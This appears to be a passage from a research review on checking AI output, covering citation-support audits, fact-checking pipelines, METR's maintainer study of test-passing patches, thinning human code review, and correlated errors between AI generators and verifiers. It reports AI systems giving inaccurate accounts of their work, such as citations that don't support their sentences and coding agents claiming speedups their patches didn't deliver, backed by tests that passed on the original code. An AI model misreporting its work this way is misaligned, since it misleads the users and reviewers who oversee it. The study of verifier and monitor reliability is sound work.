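Evidence is mixed on whether splitting text into claims makes verdicts more accurate. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check AI-written text for the job site Indeed against documents such as CVs and job adverts. Compared with giving one overall judgement, checking claim by claim raised accuracy on four criteria by between 0.2 and 10 percentage points, but lowered it on two others by 13.5 and 8.6 points. Qi and colleagues attribute those falls to outdated human labels, and a review confirmed that 67 labels were out of date. *The Alignment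 Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that earlier studies also conflict. It suggests that splitting helps only if each claim has its own matching evidence and gets a reliable verdict. Otherwise, an error on one claim can make the overall verdict wrong.

### What a fixed rule can settle

Ordinary software can do some of these checks without a model. It can look up whether a cited paper exists, whether its authors and title match the citation, and whether a quotation appears in the source. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can repeat the check.

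The check still depends on how closely a quotation must match the source. Qi and colleagues count a quotation as genuine if at least 80% of it overlaps with the source, which allows for small differences in wording. But if the source says "The treatment did not reduce deaths in older patients", a quotation that leaves out "not" could pass, because every word in it appears in the source. Requiring an exact match would catch this, but it would also reject genuine quotations over a line break or a different style of apostrophe.

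A model or a person has to check whether the source supports the claim, because this depends on meaning and can't be settled by a simple rule. For example, a paper about mice may exist and contain the quoted sentence without supporting a claim about people.

### Whether citations support the text

Citations in AI answers often pass the simple checks and fail on support. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its cited page and tested the link. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for five of the models:

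| | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

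The support figures may be too low. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant to cite. The judge also failed any sentence it was uncertain about, and the team calibrated it on only 50–100 human-reviewed judgements. But other audits also found that citations often failed to support the text. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across AI search and research systems. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of the cited statements.

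A supporting citation doesn't show where a claim came from, because a model can write the claim without using the source it cites (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026). This matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the source supports the claim. A more serious limitation is that the source may be wrong. If Whitlock was born in Leeds but the encyclopedia gives another birthplace, a checker that reads the page correctly will still make a false reject.

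### Where fact-checking errors arise

When a fact-checking system gives a wrong verdict, it may have missed the evidence or misread it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through each stage of such a system to tell these errors apart. They used 293 claims from three datasets whose annotators had recorded a verdict for each claim, along with any evidence. FEVER supplied 100 claims based on Wikipedia, and FEVER 2.0 supplied 93 that people had written to be difficult for automated checkers. The other 100 came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated.

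The system searched for passages, selected up to eight, and had Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, judge the claim. A program then applied validation rules, such as changing "supported" to "not enough information" if the model hadn't marked any passage as supporting the claim. The team first ran the system on small collections that held only the annotators' evidence, so that the search could hardly fail. They then used the full collections, which held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for each AVeriTeC claim, a set of archived web pages.

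The table covers the errors on claims with recorded evidence, and shows how far that evidence got:

| | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 (41%) |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 (31%) |
| Found, but dropped before judging | 2 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
| Complete evidence reached the model | 56 (90%) | 20 (22%) |
| The system failed to finish | 4 (6%) | 2 (2%) |
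| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, nearly all the errors came after the system had found the evidence. With the full collections, most errors occurred when some evidence was missing, but the gaps didn't necessarily cause them. All 37 errors in the first row concern AVeriTeC claims with at least one cited page missing, but other pages may have held the same information, and the system was right on 23 of the 60 claims with a missing page. Some of the 20 errors counted as having complete evidence may also have had gaps, because for AVeriTeC "complete" only meant that the model saw some passage from every cited page.

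With the full collections, the system also made 51 errors that the table leaves out, all on Wikipedia claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information". In 48 of them, the model gave a definite verdict, and Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the evidence justified it. Overall accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. A program that answered "refuted" to every AVeriTeC claim would have scored 66%.

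Search control, which means deciding what to search for and when to stop, has no row because the team tested it by swapping in more elaborate procedures. With the small collections, these procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. With the full collections, an agent that planned its own searches scored 4 points higher than a single search on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but all three differences could be due to chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims it scored 1.5 points lower, which could also be chance. Small differences mean little here because repeating the single-search check on identical inputs from the small collections changed 20 of the 293 verdicts.

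The validation rules caused some of the errors that looked like bad judgement. In 33 of the 56 errors with complete evidence in the small collections, the final verdict was "not enough information" on a claim that the annotators had settled. The model gave that verdict in 15 of those cases. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict and a rule replaced it. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning cited a passage stating that the holiday honours them and concluded that the claim was false, but the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

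Another rule looked for words such as "said" and "declared", then had the model check who had made the statement and when. It replaced ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. In one of those seven cases, the program applied the rule to the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. Together the rules reduced the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65 and made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

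### More roles or a larger model

In a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the search and gave every method the same passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. The passages mixed the annotators' evidence with material written for other claims. The team compared a single judge with a larger judge, a vote over five readings by the same judge, and a multi-role procedure they call a Tribunal.

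In the Tribunal, two model roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and software checks that each quotation exists. An auditor model then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing the proposer's interpretation. A program derives the verdict from the remaining quotations, or abstains if there are none.

| | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 |
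| 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| Vote over five readings by the 9B judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| 9B Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal decides | 195 | about 21,000 |

The larger judge did worse because it gave no definite verdict on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%). One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, and the larger one labelled the evidence insufficient. This result is weak evidence against larger models in general, because the team had developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off extended reasoning. The prompt also required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger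 model may have followed it more strictly.

Adding roles didn't work better than repetition either. The vote and the combination of judge and Tribunal each added about three percentage points and used roughly five times the tokens. On its own, the Tribunal did worse because it abstained on 132 claims. Changing which models filled its roles left the total between 153 and 164, and the results depended mostly on the auditor's model. The Tribunal has the advantage of leaving quotations for a person to inspect, but Pavlíček and colleagues didn't have readers judge whether those quotations justified the verdicts.

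The team also withheld the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The two judges and two versions of the Tribunal still gave definite verdicts on 7–14% of the claims. Between 63% and 81% of those verdicts matched the annotators'. Some of the passages may have been relevant by chance. The models may also have answered from memory, although the judges' prompt included an instruction not to. A correct verdict from memory is still a problem, because the passages don't justify it.

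One of these claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned "a prank website called React 365". Both proposing roles quoted it, and the software correctly confirmed that the quotation was genuine. But the auditor took the quotation to mean that the vegan claim came from a prank site, and the Tribunal declared the claim refuted.

Better evidence and better judges would reduce errors like this one, but the procedure still wouldn't test whether the writing is good. A research report can have a supporting source for every sentence and still answer the wrong question, bury its main finding, or recommend something its facts don't justify.

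## The view that expert people remain the standard

Only someone who knows what a research report is for can notice that it answers the wrong question. Supporters of this view think most professional work is similar, because a specification records only some of what makes work acceptable. The rest is unwritten experience and local custom, which experts can apply when they see a piece of work. They can also recognise faults that nobody thought to test for.

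Suppose someone fixes the averaging function so that it returns `None` for an empty list and passes every test. A maintainer, who helps decide what goes into a software project, might still reject the fix. The project may already have a function that does the same thing, or this one may be in a file the maintainers plan to delete. The programmer's request mentioned neither point, so no test based on it would check for them.

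Open-source software is a good place to examine this view because expert maintainers already decide which changes their projects accept. A contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer merges it or asks for revisions. Researchers can therefore compare the maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests.

### METR's maintainer study

The most direct comparison comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.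 The maintainers accepted each one or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

METR also resubmitted 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but METR didn't tell them which. This time, they accepted only 68% of the human patches.

METR adjusted the models' results by dividing each model's acceptance rate by this figure, 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%, meaning that maintainers accepted its patches half as often as human ones. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the benchmark's tests.

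On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which becomes an adjusted rate of about 34% when divided by 0.68. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

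The adjustment is reasonable but rough. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so sampling error alone could put its true value anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some patches that their own projects had merged. If so, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

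METR's adjustment also assumes that maintainers accept 68% of acceptable patches and no bad ones (a = 0.68 and f = 0 in the notation used earlier for verifiers). On that assumption, about 42% of the patches that passed the tests were unacceptable. If maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, the figure rises to about 49%.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task. But METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found over-strict tests in about 15% of the whole benchmark. The true gap may therefore be slightly smaller than METR's estimate.

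### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Maintainers rejected some patches for style, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for functional faults, because the patch didn't fix the issue, had a bug, or broke another part of the project. Patches with these faults could pass the tests because the tests were weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

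Maintainers rejecting nearly finished work over small points can't explain most of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. METR tested this by counting a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

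Differences in how strict the reviewers were may explain some of the variation between projects. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest figure could reflect the project's standards, that reviewer's own standards, or the models' difficulty with the code.

METR stresses that the study doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers didn't have continuous integration (the automated tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request), but METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model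 in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025.

A smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows how much difference missing tests can make. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and passed the human-written tests on 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and judged none mergeable. Only four of those runs had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed about 1.3 hours for a typical task. The agent's work could save time even though none of it was ready to merge. These estimates came from people who don't maintain the projects, so the later study is stronger evidence.

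### Newer models

METR's results can't show whether the gap has since closed. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, and the difference shrank when METR included only the best model at each point in time. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post, concluded from METR's data that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. The data are too noisy to support that claim. The post also pointed out that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models released after Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Later studies of newer models have used other methods, so their results are hard to compare with METR's.

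In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

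This is only weak evidence that people accept work from the two models about equally often, because more than 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged, which left little room for improvement. Hua also examined 2,019 of the study's pull requests and found that authors had merged 95% of them themselves. In 90% of cases, no other account had approved the change. A merge on GitHub is therefore often just the author's own decision, so Hua's result is a poor measure of what an independent expert would accept.

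Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for its benchmark FrontierCode. The developers based the tasks on projects they maintain and listed the faults that would make them block a merge. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the developers spent over 40 hours on each task. Tests, other programs and an LLM judge check each patch against the list. A patch with any blocking fault scores 0, and the others get a score for overall quality. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100.

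These scores suggest that a newer model still often fell short of maintainers' standards. But the tasks are harder than METR's, and no maintainer reviewed each patch, so the scores can't be used to measure how much the gap has changed. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and its leaderboard now uses version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

### Three shortfalls of automated checks

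Maintainers may reject a patch that passes its tests because it breaks a requirement that nobody wrote down. One FrontierCode task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compares the output can't detect a problem. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer considered this a reason to block the patch.

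A model or a simple program can often check such a requirement once a maintainer has written it down, but it is hard to think of the requirement beforehand. FrontierCode tested its criteria on deliberately bad solutions that might pass and unusual solutions that ought to pass, then revised the criteria. This makes sense for a benchmark that many developers will use, but 40 hours of preparation is far too much for an ordinary change that a maintainer could review in minutes.

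Other requirements are well known but hard to test. Nearly all developers want secure code, but adding "the code must be secure" to a specification doesn't give them a way to check it. A test has to attempt a particular attack, and attackers can try others. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a benchmark on which 57% of one agent's solutions worked correctly but only 11.8% were secure. It also cites a study in which the structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of the agents' runs. Specialised tools can measure some of this, but passing an ordinary test suite is poor evidence that code is secure or well structured.

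Tools that measure quality may also miss what maintainers care about. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from older and newer models on tasks that both had solved. It used two programs to look for security and maintenance problems, and also measured running time and memory. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4, but on the 71 they both solved, its patches were not consistently better by any of these measures. DeepSeek's models showed the same pattern. METR's maintainers did notice better code quality in Claude 4.5 Sonnet than in Claude 4 Opus. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different, but the programs may also be unable to detect improvements that a maintainer would notice.

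Experts may disagree about what is acceptable. One maintainer might block the mixed use of `LOG_WARNING` while another might consider it harmless. METR's 68% is indirect evidence of such disagreement, since someone had already approved every human patch. It could also reflect standards that changed over the years, or one person judging differently on different days. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones, so its data can't separate these explanations. In mathematics too, the two experts who graded olympiad proofs for Ospanov and colleagues didn't always give the same marks.

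Better tests can't resolve a disagreement of this kind. A program can apply one maintainer's preference consistently, but another maintainer will consider some of its verdicts wrong. The project has to adopt a rule or let one person decide. Such disagreement also limits how well any automated verifier can score against human verdicts. If two maintainers agree 80% of the time, a verifier that perfectly copied the first one's judgement would have a 20% error rate when scored against the second one's decisions.

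### What reviewers miss

Disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake, but experts do miss real faults. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found flawed tasks even though three developers had already screened each one. The auditors had an advantage because they concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing, but the original reviewers had still missed or tolerated many problems that others later considered serious.

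Reviewers can also accept a claim without checking it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied patches in which coding agents claimed to make programs faster or less wasteful. Of the 30 measured patches that maintainers had merged, 18 met the study's standard for delivering the promised improvement, while nine had no significant benefit or made performance worse. Many of the patches came with tests that could have reassured a maintainer, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the original code, so they couldn't show that the patch had fixed anything.

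In this case, even an expert reading of the code is a poor substitute for running it. A maintainer can follow the reasoning behind an optimisation and agree with it, but only a measurement will show whether the program is faster. The study shows that expert acceptance is weak evidence for a claim the expert hasn't tested. It doesn't establish that the patches' descriptions persuaded the maintainers, who may have merged some patches because the code was simpler.

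Neither example shows how often experts miss defects. To measure that, researchers would have to give experts a mix of sound patches and patches with planted defects, then count the false accepts and false rejects. METR's study estimates only how often maintainers reject work that somebody had already accepted. Without knowing how often experts accept defective work, people who treat expert verdicts as correct can't tell how many accepted outputs are faulty.

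### Review under load

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. People reviewing AI output at work usually have less time, and there is now far more for them to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

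The company reached its goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
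| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. Those 100 grew to 310, of which 32%, or about 99, had none. Reviewers commented on about the same number of changes per month as before, and most of their extra work was approvals without comment, which leave no evidence of whether the reviewer read the change carefully.

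He and colleagues found no increase in problems after human review declined, although one might expect an increase if that review had been catching many serious faults. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against the view that every change needs an expert reader. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or people may not have been catching many. But these measures leave out security weaknesses, service failures and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, and some of those problems may take years to appear. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

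Public projects show similar patterns. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing that takes place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. About 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use were reviewed by another person, compared with under 30% for the contributors who appeared to automate the most. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower than for the others, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted.

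*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether. Part of its evidence is that the best systems solved over 50% of SWE-bench Verified by late 2024, up from about 2% for an early system based on GPT-4. METR's study weakens that argument, because maintainers would have rejected many of the patches behind such scores. Fixing an issue is also a different task from judging someone else's fix. The argument is stronger when agents are compared with human review as it actually happens, since an automated reviewer may well find more faults than a person who approves a change without reading it closely.

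Companies can still reserve expert attention for the changes where it matters most. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. At the company they studied, AI tools were writing about 90% of pull requests by the end of the period, and nearly a third of all pull requests had no human review. For many of those changes, the only reviewer was another AI model, which might miss the same kinds of errors as the one that wrote the code.

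## Does a verifier make the same mistakes as the generator?

A reviewing model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose the generator missed the requirement that the averaging function handle an empty list. If the reviewer misses it too, it will accept the function, and the programmer will learn nothing from its verdict. People who rely on a second model, or on a second pass by the same model, expect the two sets of errors to differ often enough for the check to be useful, but those who prefer external checks doubt this.

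### How shared errors weaken a second check

Suppose two verifiers each accept 30% of wrong outputs, and a user keeps only the outputs that both accept. If the verifiers' errors are independent, the second accepts 30% of the wrong outputs that the first accepted, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong outputs pass both. If both verifiers accept the same wrong outputs, the second removes none of those the first accepted, and 30% still pass.

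For most pairs of verifiers, the errors probably fall somewhere between independent and identical. If each verifier accepts a share f of wrong outputs, and their errors on those outputs have correlation ρ (0 if independent, 1 if identical), then both accept a share f² + ρf(1 − f). With f = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, this is 0.09 + 0.084, or 17.4%.

An average f, the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, can also hide errors that the verifier never catches. Suppose it always accepts a particular 20% of wrong outputs and accepts each of the others 12.5% of the time. The average is still 30%. A second check brings this down to about 21%, but further checks can't bring it below 20%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) develops a theory of such chains of checks and concludes that researchers have to measure f on the generator's own errors, which a verifier may be especially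 likely to miss.

### Models judging their own wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests whether a verifier makes the same mistakes as the generator. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

That figure might only mean that the models are lenient. The team therefore had each of the six models judge all six models' wrong answers, using the same prompt and without saying which model wrote each answer. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models', with adjusted odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

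The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an acceptance rate of 50% means odds of 1. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. If a verifier accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own comparable errors. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it would accept about 90%.

Testing every verifier on every generator's errors helps to show whether a model favours its own errors or those errors are harder for any verifier to spot. Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own errors and 50% of model B's. Either explanation could apply, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors seem to have been harder to spot in *Hard2Verify*. If B also accepts 80% of A's errors and 50% of its own, A's errors are more convincing. If B instead accepts 50% of A's errors and 80% of its own, each model favours its own. A merely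 lenient verifier would accept a large share of both models' errors. Jin and colleagues estimated each verifier's leniency and how convincing each generator's errors were. Their odds ratios describe the remaining effect of using the same model as verifier and generator.

Much of this effect seems to be a preference for the model's own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own correct answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' correct answers. For wrong answers, the difference was about 18 points. The average gap between these two differences, 7 points, is statistically significant, but it falls to about 3 points without one model, Gemma-4-E4B.

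A model can favour its own answers without recognising its own style. If it solves the question again and gets the same answer, it will naturally accept it. When the team hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, the new answer repeated the error, or was compatible with it, in 79% of cases. Only about 8% of the new answers were right. With the model's verdicts as feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of checking and revising.

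The size of these effects may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small and medical images seem especially difficult. In a sample comparison, false-accept rates were 22–34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

### Related and unrelated verifiers

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern on nine text benchmarks covering maths, logic, puzzles and factual knowledge. They compared how well models checked their own solutions, those of related models (such as a smaller Llama 3) and those of unrelated models. They measured verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the solutions the verifier accepted. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of unrelated models. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and related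 models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from unrelated models.

Part of the difference in gain comes from the generator's accuracy. If a generator is right 90% of the time, even a perfect verifier can add only 10 points. A strong model therefore has less room to improve its own answers than those of weaker models. False-accept rates don't have this problem, but a strong model's few remaining errors may be hard for any verifier to catch. Lu and colleagues' averages don't separate this difficulty from a bias towards the model's own errors, so the medical study is better evidence of that bias.

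Reasoning models may also gain little from checking their solutions because they have already done so while writing them. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model missed an error during that first check, it will probably miss it again.

One study measured how closely a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own across all the problems. It converted each solution into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar lists, and compared the lists. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, the more similar the solutions were, the more wrong solutions the verifier accepted and the smaller the gain from verification. Among 24 pairs of related models, verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when similarity was higher,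 but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes verifiers to accept wrong solutions.

### A second pass against token probabilities

A second pass by the same model should also be compared with the probabilities that the first pass already produces. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) makes this comparison on multiple-choice questions, using five small open models. The two baselines are the average and the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the chosen answer. For the second pass, each model scored its own answer using the true-or-false method of Kadavath and colleagues. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

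| AUROC | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: second pass | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
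| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On ARC-Challenge, the second pass easily beat the average for the first three models, but the average was barely better than chance there. For Qwen-7B, the second pass's advantage was 0.33 over the average but only 0.13 over the sum. If Qwen-7B answered only the highest-scoring half of the questions, its error rate would be 12.1% with the second pass and 14.8% with the sum. If it answered the highest-scoring 80%, the sum would do better, with 23.5% errors against 27.1%. The comparison with the sum isn't exact, because the average and the sum can pick different answers and Phalod tested the second pass only on those picked by the average.

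On TruthfulQA, the sum beat the second pass for every model. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 is below chance, so it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. The wording of the prompt also mattered more on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge. Presenting the check as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 on TruthfulQA, but never changed AUROC by more than 0.026 on ARC-Challenge.

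This is roughly what we would expect if the second pass can catch a slip in reasoning but not a misconception the model has learned. Phalod considers this explanation but notes that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that self-checks measure a model's internal state, not whether its answer is true. That description is right, but the internal state can still be closely related to the truth, as Qwen-7B's 0.886 on ARC-Challenge shows.

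### Shared errors across companies

Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee different errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If their results match on 91%, that is 9 points higher out of a possible 18, so the similarity is 0.5. The researchers' measure, CAPA, refines this by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each option.

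Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, though the study doesn't establish why.

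Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. Among 71 models, when two both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. Such wrongly marked answers would make up a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate models, so they could also explain part of the trend.

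In forecasting, highly correlated errors don't necessarily mean that models share a misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But even two forecasters that gave every event a 50% chance would have identical errors, because both would be compared with the same outcomes.

Shared errors also limit the value of a panel of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes its nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with an expected number below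 one if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206, so its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

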